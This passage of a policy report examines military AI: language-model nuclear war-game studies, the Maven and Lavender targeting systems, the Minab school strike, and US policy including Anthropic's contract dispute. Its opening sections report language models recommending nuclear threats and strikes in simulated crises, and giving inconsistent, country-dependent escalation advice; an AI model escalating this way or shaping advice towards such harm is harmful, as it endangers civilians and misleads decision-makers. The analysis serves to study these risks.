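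Payne's most interesting result is that GPT-5.2 won more often and escalated further in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, but won six of the eight that ended on a fixed turn. The median of the highest rung it reached in each game rose from 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with, some of which threatened a state's survival. But GPT-5.2 also crossed the nuclear threshold in a contest over mining rights, where only the deadline and a winner-takes-all rule added pressure.

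A deadline of this kind differs from a fast opponent. On a known last turn, which real crises rarely have, a losing player has little reason to hold back because the other side cannot retaliate.

The accident rule bears more directly on speed. If each nuclear-level decision has a 10 percent chance of going wrong, ten of them have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one accident. Machines that make more such decisions in a day would then have more accidents, even if no single decision became riskier. But Payne wrote that risk into the program, so it is an assumption of the games and not a result.

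### A larger test with very little nuclear use

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure that looks incompatible with Payne's. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne used. In 76 of the scenarios, the models advised a nuclear-armed state on how far to escalate. They could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording to turn all 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times.

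Claude never recommended nuclear use, and each of the other models recommended it in fewer than 2 percent of its escalation answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

Much of the apparent conflict with Payne arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 percent of games would include at least one. Payne's rules, his scenarios and an opponent that was also escalating presumably explain much of the remaining gap.

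When a model is used as an adviser, its inconsistency may matter more than its average answer. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. The advice also varied by country. The models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States, although the researchers point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

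The models only answered single multiple-choice questions. They faced no opponent and could not ask for more information or send a private message. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, the models chose it 19 percent of the time. The researchers collected no human answers, so the test can't show whether a model is more aggressive than a person. Of the four experiments with language models, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues allows that comparison, but its models are older than those in the other experiments, except the one by Rivera and colleagues.

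### Would leaders listen?

Two of the four experiments with language models asked the models only for advice. In the other two, Rivera and colleagues and Payne let the models decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which, as Payne says, nobody proposes to do in reality. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that no government will ever give AI that decision. US law calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should not have authority to launch. The commentary gives more weight to political leaders' vanity than to law, arguing that they trust their own judgement far too much to give up the most important decision of their lives. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

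The commentary gets Payne's result wrong, though. It reports that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", but the figure is a share of games. It also says a newspaper headline was accurate in describing the models as readier for nuclear war than their "human counterparts", although no humans played.

The commentary's main argument holds despite these mistakes, and it shows that Payne's games are a poor forecast of how a nuclear war would start. The commentary is more concerned with weapons that leave people less time, especially hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre around sensors and come much closer before anyone detects them. It estimates that they cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. As in missile defence, the time pressure comes from how the weapon flies.

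A leader who makes the final decision can still get bad advice, because a model can shape the intelligence summary and the list of options before the leader sees them. The effect depends on whether people defer to machines, and none of these experiments compared teams that received a model's recommendation with teams that did not.

Evidence that people rely too much on automation comes from studies other than war games. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people given a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. In a later study, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found this automation bias more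 likely among people who had a little knowledge of AI and overrated it than among people with more experience.

Lamparth and colleagues told some teams of human experts that the new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. The difference had no significant effect on what the experts recommended. This suggests that even specialists may not adjust their trust to a machine's stated reliability, though that is not the same as deferring to the machine.

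People may defer more to machines as machines sound more human. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, argue that leaders may mistake a fluent answer for a reasoned judgement, and may even treat the machine as responsible for a decision to go to war. This is not an experimental finding, but it is plausible, because the aid in Skitka's experiment misled people even though it could not defend its advice in conversation.

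### Horowitz on confidence

Horowitz, a political scientist, thinks psychology and organisational behaviour will affect nuclear risk more than the technology itself. In his account, people at first trust a new technology too much. Then, often after accidents, they trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do.

In the first speed-race game of the previous section, speed was worth 1 and the expected loss from accidents was L. If leaders believe L is 0.5 when it is actually 1.5, they switch to machines and end up worse off than if they had kept people in charge. If they believe L is 1.5 when it is actually 0.5, they keep people in charge and give up an advantage.

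Patriot fits the first two periods well, with overconfidence after the 1991 war and a lasting restriction after the shootings of 2003. The third period may be much harder to reach with nuclear weapons. Experience corrects people's expectations only if they see the machine succeed and fail, and, as Horowitz notes, there is no large body of data on nuclear attacks for a warning system to learn from.

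He sets out the arguments on both sides of whether AI makes nuclear war more likely, and says there isn't yet the evidence to settle it. Fast conventional fighting could make leaders fear defeat before they have time to think, and tempt them to launch on warning or to authorize subordinates in advance to launch. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov judged a Soviet alert of an American attack to be false, and an officer who trusts automated warnings may not do the same. On the other hand, militaries want systems that work, leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and software that detects a launch sooner would give them more time.

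Horowitz expects the outcome to depend mainly on how confident each state is in its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In the game, a secure second strike reduces the disadvantage of being slow. If a human-paced state facing a machine-paced rival gets 1.8 instead of 1, machines are worth using only when L is below 0.2. Horowitz therefore thinks that states that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate than the United States.

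The speed race could also start if AI helped a military to track an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, although Horowitz doubts that it will do so reliably any time soon. A state that feared losing those weapons would have a reason to automate its warning and launch systems, even if its rival kept people in charge of every decision to fire.

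## Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

Before an air force attacks, its staff have to find targets, check them and match each one to a weapon. Israel used software for much of this work in Gaza from October 2023, and the United States did so in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Officially, people made the final decision to strike in both campaigns. Their control depended on how many targets they had to approve and what they could check in the time available.

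### From sensor data to a strike

Militaries collect far more imagery than they can review. Breaking Defense (2024) quotes a description of seven-person teams who worked seven days a week, reviewed 15 percent of their drone video and threw the rest away. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Keeping up would therefore have taken about 31,000 analysts.

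CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describe how the Pentagon's main targeting platform deals with this. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources of data in 2024. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. Computer-vision models search drone video and satellite pictures for objects such as vehicles, and draw a yellow box around each one on the user's screen.
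2. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
3. Staff fix the object's location, discard anything they may not lawfully attack, and rank what remains.
4. An algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. An officer with the authority to do so picks an option and orders the strike.
6. Analysts study new pictures to see what the strike did.

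People can stop a mistake when they check the label, when they select targets and when they order the strike. These checks are not independent, because the officer who gives the order may see only a location, a description and a choice of weapons, and may have to trust that an analyst examined the picture carefully.

Maven later added language models and has used Claude, made by Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon is covered in the next section. According to CSIS, such models let analysts ask questions about the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, said in an NPR interview that Claude can help with "everything short of sign-off", including pairing weapons with targets. Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role* includes a partial transcript of the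 interview.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled in March 2026 that his people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software does the gathering, commanders can use the time saved to check targets more closely or to strike more of them. CSIS says Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but that depends on how commanders use the time.

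### Lavender

Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as possible targets, has to infer membership of an armed group from people's data, because membership can't be recognised by sight as a tank can. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses a method called positive unlabelled learning. Engineers give the software the records of suspected militants and of a much larger population whose status nobody has checked. The software finds features that the suspects share and scores everyone else by their resemblance to the suspects. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, who headed Israel's signals-intelligence unit, suggested features such as sharing a chat group with a known militant, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, which civilians under bombardment also do.

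Most of what outsiders know about Lavender's use comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and officers set the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people, most of them supposed junior militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand and judged that Lavender was right about 90 percent of them. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the evidence behind it.

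If 10 percent of the full list was wrong, Lavender had wrongly marked 3,700 people. The real figure may have been higher, because the 10 percent came from one sample. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that on days without enough targets they attacked "at a lower threshold", which meant including people with lower scores, who are less likely to be militants. Another source said that the training data included civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to pick out civilians who communicated in similar ways.

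B. said that he had "zero added value as a human". He spent about 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man. Hamas's armed wing has no women, so a woman's voice on the phone meant Lavender had probably made a mistake. But B. said that most of its mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and this check could not catch those.

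Lavender produced many targets, but guided bombs were still expensive and scarce. "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people," one officer said. Three of the sources said the Israeli army therefore used unguided bombs on junior targets. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted operators when a target came home, usually at night and to his family, and the bomb then brought down the whole house. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

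The officers' accounts partly conflict. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Others said free use of Lavender's list began only after two weeks, and that the list of people to track at home grew later still. So the number of people who died because Lavender marked them is very uncertain, although the magazine puts it in the thousands.

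The officers described pressure from their own commanders, and none described an enemy whose machines were outpacing them. B. remembered the commanders shouting, "Bring us more targets." Another officer added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Israel had aircraft ready to bomb but too few names, and Lavender supplied more. This demand for more targets can reduce human review to a formality even when there is no race for speed.

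### Israel's reply

The Israeli military denied the central claims in a statement published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. The military also defended unguided bombs as standard weapons that aircraft computers can release accurately, and said a clear majority of its munitions were guided.

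The military's first denial is hard to accept because Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at the signals-intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. The military's statement about analysts is harder to test, since it described the rules while the officers described what they did. The claim about guided munitions could be true even if every strike on a junior target used an unguided bomb. A US intelligence estimate reported in December 2023 put the unguided share of munitions at about 45 percent.

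*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully check such claims unless Israel opens its systems to inspection. It still concludes from the available evidence that Israel used these tools more for speed than for accuracy. The evidence for 20-second reviews is testimony from people who did the work, which is stronger than rumour but weaker than a log of what each officer looked at.

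### Maven's output and staff

The best-known figures for Maven come from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports them as follows:

| | Targets processed per day |
|---|---|
| Before Maven's computer vision | fewer than 100 |
| With computer vision | 1,000 |
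| With Claude added | 5,000 |

According to CSIS, Manson's book also cites an unnamed official at the agency for a tenfold and then a fivefold increase, so the two reports may come from the same person. It's also unclear what counts as processing a target, which could mean a full check by a lawyer and a commander or only passing a detection from one screen to the next. The figures are plausible as a measure of what the software can handle, but they do not show that anyone has properly considered 5,000 targets in a day.

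The staffing figure is better sourced. Probasco and her colleagues studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped to develop Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. They interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. They concluded that the corps, with about 20 staff, could match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

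This is a reduction of 99 percent, though the comparison slightly overstates the software's effect. The Iraq cell worked in a real war, while the corps fired at practice targets. At least 21 companies contributed software, and the count of 20 excludes their engineers, who revised it every 90 days. In one case, soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate and had to ask the developers to improve it. Some of the saved labour has moved from the army's headquarters to its contractors, but nothing in the study suggests that this amounts to anywhere near 2,000 people.

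Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared the work equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. A single officer who had to approve every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each.

Faster targeting is also not necessarily more accurate. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the same corps.

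### The pace of strikes on Iran

American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to CSIS. Admiral Cooper said that AI had cut some processes from hours or even days to seconds. Vision of Humanity reports 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one target may need several strikes, but they suggest that much of the first day's bombing came in those 12 hours.

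The first day is a poor measure of how fast Maven works, because the United States and Israel chose when to start the war and their staffs could have drawn up the opening list over weeks or months. The longer record is more useful. Steckler reports more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or about 325 excluding the first day.

If Maven could really process 5,000 targets a day, the campaign used about 7 percent of its capacity, and Maven could have processed all 13,000 targets in less than three days. Even the earlier version, with computer vision alone, could have processed targets about three times as fast as the campaign required. The oldest method, at fewer than 100 a day, could not have kept up without a long list prepared in advance. On these figures, computer vision may well have allowed more strikes, but the language model's fivefold gain is very unlikely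 to have raised the total.

The limit was now something else, most likely aircraft and munitions. Suppose each target needs two weapons and each aircraft carries four. Striking 5,000 targets a day would then take 10,000 weapons and 2,500 sorties, while striking 340 would take 170 sorties. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the whole coalition flew fewer than 1,400 sorties of all kinds a day.

Gaza offers some support for this. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, or about 320 a day, including a week-long truce. The rate in Iran was almost the same, even though Iran is a huge country far from most American bases and Gaza is a small strip bordering Israel. This may be a coincidence, and the two militaries may count targets differently. But the Israeli officer who described a "munitions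 economy" gave a shortage of bombs as the main reason for ending attacks on junior militants, when tens of thousands of names were reportedly available.

A shortage of targets worth hitting may also have been the limit. At 5,000 a day, the American list would have reached 190,000 targets in 38 days, and planners might have struggled to find that many in Iran. Nobody outside the military can tell how much each of these explanations matters without daily figures for flights, weapons and rejected targets. The language model could also have helped in a way the totals don't show, by shortening the delay before a strike on a missile launcher that was about to move.

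Steckler writes that faster targeting greatly increased the speed and scale of the air strikes without leading to strategic success, and compares the count of targets with the count of bombs dropped on Vietnam. AI may well have reduced the staff cost of each target struck, but that does not mean it reduced the cost of achieving strategic goals or the total cost of the war. A later section covers the total cost.

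When the supply of bombs and aircraft limits the number of strikes, faster analysis cannot add many more. It can let a military plan the same number with fewer staff, or give existing staff more time to check each strike.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes the attack as the deadliest reported strike of the war. A UN fact-finding mission found that it killed at least 156 people, most of them children, according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (YAC News, 2026).

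President Trump publicly blamed Iran at first. The UN mission concluded that the Americans had aimed a Tomahawk at the school and that the strike was a war crime. If the mission is right about the aim, the main question is how a school came to be on the target list.

Bloomberg reported in September that flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed to the school strike, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that report. Its headline goes too far, because the summary lists AI as one of four causes and the Pentagon has published no conclusion. Palantir, which builds Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery", September 2026). Anthropic's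 chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...", June 2026).

The four causes can easily work together. An old picture leaves a building with the wrong label. Software copies the label into a target list, where it looks like every other entry. With fewer staff, nobody checks the label against a recent picture, and the officer who approves the strike assumes that somebody has. In that case, people used the AI in place of the check that would have found the children, and the AI itself did not mistake them for soldiers. Until investigators publish what the software displayed and who looked at it, this is only the most likely account.

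The speed of Iranian machines does not explain why the planners of this strike did not check the school again. Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, they did not have a missile flying towards them. The school could not move, and the attackers had picked the date. Even on the first day, 1,000 targets were only a fifth of what Maven could reportedly process.

The official inquiry has moved slowly. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*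 (2026), citing Bloomberg, said that the report had been nearly finished for months and that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to expect no release before the 3 November elections. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

### What careful review would cost

Reviewing 5,000 targets takes 28 person-hours at 20 seconds each, the time B. spent on a Lavender target, and 2,500 person-hours at 30 minutes each. The table gives the person-hours for three daily totals of targets, and the number of people needed if each spends a full eight-hour shift on reviews.

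| Targets per day | 20 seconds each | 5 minutes each | 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 (average in Iran) | 2 hours, 1 person | 28 hours, 4 people | 170 hours, 21 people |
| 1,000 (first day in Iran) | 6 hours, 1 person | 83 hours, 10 people | 500 hours, 63 people |
| 5,000 (Maven's reported capacity) | 28 hours, 4 people | 417 hours, 52 people | 2,500 hours, about 310 people |

This estimate assumes that each review takes 30 minutes, which should be enough time to open a recent picture, look at what surrounds the building and read the intelligence behind the entry. At the pace of the Iran campaign, these reviews would have needed 21 people a day, about as many as the whole Scarlet Dragon cell. At 5,000 targets a day, they would need 310 people. With the 20 in the cell, the total would be 330, still only about a sixth of the 2,000 who worked on urgent targets in 2003.

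Reviewing each target for half an hour would cost little compared with striking it. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, including training and overheads, the review adds $50 per target, or $250,000 a day for 5,000 targets. Using just one $20,000 drone on each target would cost $100 million a day, 400 times as much, so a military that can afford the strikes can also afford the reviews.

Trained people are harder to find than money. An armed force cannot hire 310 cleared analysts in the first week of a war, so it has to employ them beforehand, at about $62 million a year on the same assumptions, while most of them have no strikes to review. Cutting their jobs therefore looks like a sensible saving until a war starts. Erfan describes such a cut, saying the US office for protecting civilians was "gutted" before the Minab strike.

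Human review also delays attacks. Half an hour makes no difference to an attack on a bridge, but a mobile launcher can move away in that time. For a long list, the delay depends on the number of reviewers. Reviewing Lavender's 37,000 names for half an hour each would have taken 18,500 hours. A hundred analysts could have finished in 23 days, but Israel's commanders wanted to bomb at once.

Race pressure and cost pressure both favor shorter human reviews. Suppose two rivals have the same software and enough weapons for 5,000 targets a day, but one employs four reviewers who take 20 seconds per target and the other employs 310 who take half an hour. The first strikes sooner, spends less on staff and can double its output by adding four people. On the second side, officers who fear losing the race and officials looking for savings will both want to shorten the reviews. In many other arguments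 about military technology, these groups disagree because people worried about the enemy ask for more money and people worried about the budget resist.

One compromise is to review only the doubtful cases. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, suggests common rules under which a high-confidence identification could authorise immediate action, a medium one would require human review and a low one would require more intelligence. If four-fifths of the 5,000 targets got 20 seconds and the rest got 30 minutes, the work would take 522 hours, or about 65 people working eight hours each. But software can assign high confidence to a wrong identification. A phone that a militant has given to his brother keeps its incriminating history, and a school that an old record lists as a military building may match that record. Random checks of high-confidence targets would catch some of these errors but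 would need more staff.

Another proposal comes from ARI, a US advocacy group, which wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. An officer who was approving 1,000 targets an hour could still approve 720 under that rule. B. had 20 seconds, four times the proposed minimum, and still considered himself a rubber stamp. Requiring the reviewer to look at specific evidence, such as a picture less than a month old, would do more than setting a minimum time.

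Kreps also wants every AI recommendation to carry a record of the time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence. These records cost little to store and would let investigators find out whether Maven put the school in Minab on the list, and whether anyone opened the picture before approving the strike.

So far, the shortage of aircraft and bombs has limited how much a military can gain by cutting review. The US campaign in Iran struck few enough targets that about 20 people could have properly checked each day's list. If a force could launch 5,000 cheap drones a day, review would become the slowest part of the operation, and commanders would have a much stronger reason to skip it.

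## The US drive to adopt AI and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The race argument predicts that governments will give decisions to machines because they fear a rival's machines, even when they distrust their own. American officials in 2026 talk about military AI in these terms, but their reasons are more domestic than the argument predicts, and the armed forces have adopted AI more slowly than their leaders want.

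### The "AI-first" strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a six-page strategy directing the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He also ordered seven projects. Each has a single leader, reports progress monthly and had six months to give a first demonstration with its intended users.

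Three of the projects concern fighting. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Of the two intelligence projects, one aims to turn knowledge of enemy technology into new weapons "in hours not years", and the other concerns deterrence. Of the last two projects, one gives commercial AI models to three million civilian and military staff, and the other automates office work.

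The unclassified text does not order commanders to take people out of decisions to fire, but Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system does what people intend. In the payoff table for missile defence, machines were the better choice only if the expected loss from accidents was smaller than the value of speed. Hegseth asserts that it is smaller for every use, from translating documents to planning strikes, without estimating either quantity.

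He is mostly talking about how fast the Pentagon buys and installs software, so this is a race to adopt AI. He wants soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and he created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials will rank projects by speed and impact and review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

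These incentives could weaken human control even if no enemy automates anything. The strategy bases future funding partly on how much people use each system. An officer can raise a system's usage figure by accepting more of its proposals, but not by checking them carefully.

Hegseth writes of "adversaries" and "the enemy" but never mentions China. He says the United States must build on its lead, and he attributes the race to the accelerating pace of innovation in America's own private sector. This fits the race argument poorly, because on this account the Pentagon is trying to keep up with its suppliers. Classified annexes may contain more about rivals.

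The drive continued on 30 September, when Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, the leaders of the Pentagon's Project Agincourt set near-term deadlines for organizing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

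### What China says it wants

Chinese documents fit the race argument better, because they express fear of a stronger rival, the motive that a security dilemma requires. China's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, accuses the United States of provoking competition among major countries. It warns of "technology surprise" and a growing technological gap, and concedes that the Chinese military still lags far behind the world's leading forces. It also predicts that "intelligent warfare" is on the horizon. In October 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

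Beijing has also said the opposite of "speed wins". In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage and to keep weapons under human control. Such a paper is easy to write, and a country that is behind has an interest in asking the country ahead to slow down. Still, none of these texts commits China's military to letting machines decide ahead of people, and Kania's point about leaders who distrust their subordinates gives some reason to think it might hesitate to do so.

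### The rule on autonomous weapons

The American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is Defense Department policy and not a statute, so on a literal reading the Barrier Removal Board could waive parts of it. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon last updated it in January 2023.

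The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* sets a loose standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a more exact procedure. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approvals no longer cover it.

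Senior review will be hard to combine with monthly software updates. Suppose a drone gets a new target-recognition model every month and a review takes three months. If every new model counts as a substantial change, the drone will always be under review, but if none does, within a year it will be using a model twelve versions removed from the one officials approved. Someone has to decide which updates count as substantial, and the AI-first strategy gives that person a strong reason to let updates through without a new review.

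A second gap is that the directive covers weapons but leaves out most of the software that proposes targets for people to approve. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender was using a decision-support system, so a rule written only for autonomous weapons would not have applied to his work.

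President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive on 5 June 2026, in the same memorandum that told the armed forces to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon had 90 days, until early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted, and it must review the directive every year after that. No revised text appears to be public. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* asks for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". An autonomous weapon could meet that description and still choose its own targets, as long as the right commander had ordered its launch.

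### Anthropic's two limits

Hegseth's strategy also gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon then took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. One was to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might spy on or sabotage military systems.

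The Pentagon reasonably argues that an elected government should decide how its forces fight within the law, and that a commander cannot depend on software whose maker might object halfway through an operation. But American law does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons, so when the contract allows "any lawful use," the main remaining limit is the directive, which the Pentagon writes itself.

Steckler reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed Pentagon contracts without the guardrails that Anthropic had demanded, and that both faced criticism and resignations as a result. Google had also faced protests in 2018, when thousands of employees opposed its work on Project Maven, and it let the contract lapse. Other companies built Maven into the system used over Iran, so Google's refusal mainly changed who supplied the military. In 2025 Google lifted its own ban on AI for weapons.

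No Chinese company was bidding for these contracts, so the competition that undercut Anthropic came from American suppliers. A supplier can keep a limit in place only while replacing that supplier would be harder for the buyer than accepting the limit. Hegseth's strategy makes replacement easier because it requires modular systems, in which another company can swap out a component without the main contractor's help. Replacing Claude was apparently still difficult in early 2026, since Maven reportedly ran it during the war on Iran, which began in the middle of the dispute.

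The June memorandum made it riskier for suppliers to insist on limits. Agencies must end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Waivers last a year at most. Contracts must also bar suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. Under the memorandum, AI must not enable unauthorised surveillance, which is close to one of Anthropic's two limits, but the government decides which surveillance is authorised.

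This is fairly strong evidence that one company cannot keep a limit in place if its competitors will drop it. A legal limit would apply whichever company won the contract. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, though that is only an early step towards a law.

### Is there enough money for an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre uses a definition of an arms race from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, who studied how arms races lead to war. Wallace wrote that military budgets had historically grown by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but that in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent.

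In 2021 Scharre used a Bloomberg Government estimate of $5 billion for the Pentagon's AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget. According to Steckler, the Pentagon's latest request includes $4.2 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", about 0.3 percent of the $1.5 trillion total. Because the newer figure covers only infrastructure, comparing the two doesn't show whether AI's share of the budget has risen or fallen since 2020.

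AI's small share of the budget is weaker evidence against an arms race than it seems, because Wallace's definition concerns growth. If AI research spending had grown by 25 percent a year from 2020, the top of his range, it would have reached $19 billion in 2026, which is still less than 2 percent of a budget of about $1 trillion.

The extra $14 billion over six years also supports Scharre, because it would have added only about a third of a percentage point a year to the growth of the total budget. AI spending alone is therefore too small to produce an arms race in Wallace's sense. The $1.5 trillion request is about 50 percent larger than the 2026 budget and would easily pass Wallace's threshold for one country if Congress approved it, but the AI infrastructure line makes up less than 1 percent of the increase.

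### Cutting corners without a rival

Scharre is more worried about safety than about money. He describes a race to the bottom, in which a military may skip tests to field AI before its competitors. His most detailed example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Its developers planned 103 tests of vortex ring state, a dangerous airflow condition, but ran 33 under schedule pressure. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could.

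The example supports Scharre's worry about testing but not his explanation. The manager attributed the rush to a funding deadline, not to a foreign competitor. If the Pentagon fields unsafe AI, that alone won't show that fear of China was the reason.

A slow bureaucracy can still act hastily. The Pentagon put the F-35 fighter into production before its first test flight, even though the aircraft took 25 years to go from first concept to first operational deployment.

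Testing has since become harder to do well. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent, according to Steckler. The law still requires realistic field tests of weapons, which the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive, but about a quarter of the former staff must now oversee them. Officials use these tests to learn how often a system fails, so with fewer tests the Pentagon knows less about the risk that Hegseth says is worth taking.

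In 2021 Scharre advised governments to stop talking about an "AI arms race" because such talk could encourage other states to take shortcuts too. Hegseth used the phrase in his strategy.

### Eight barriers to adoption

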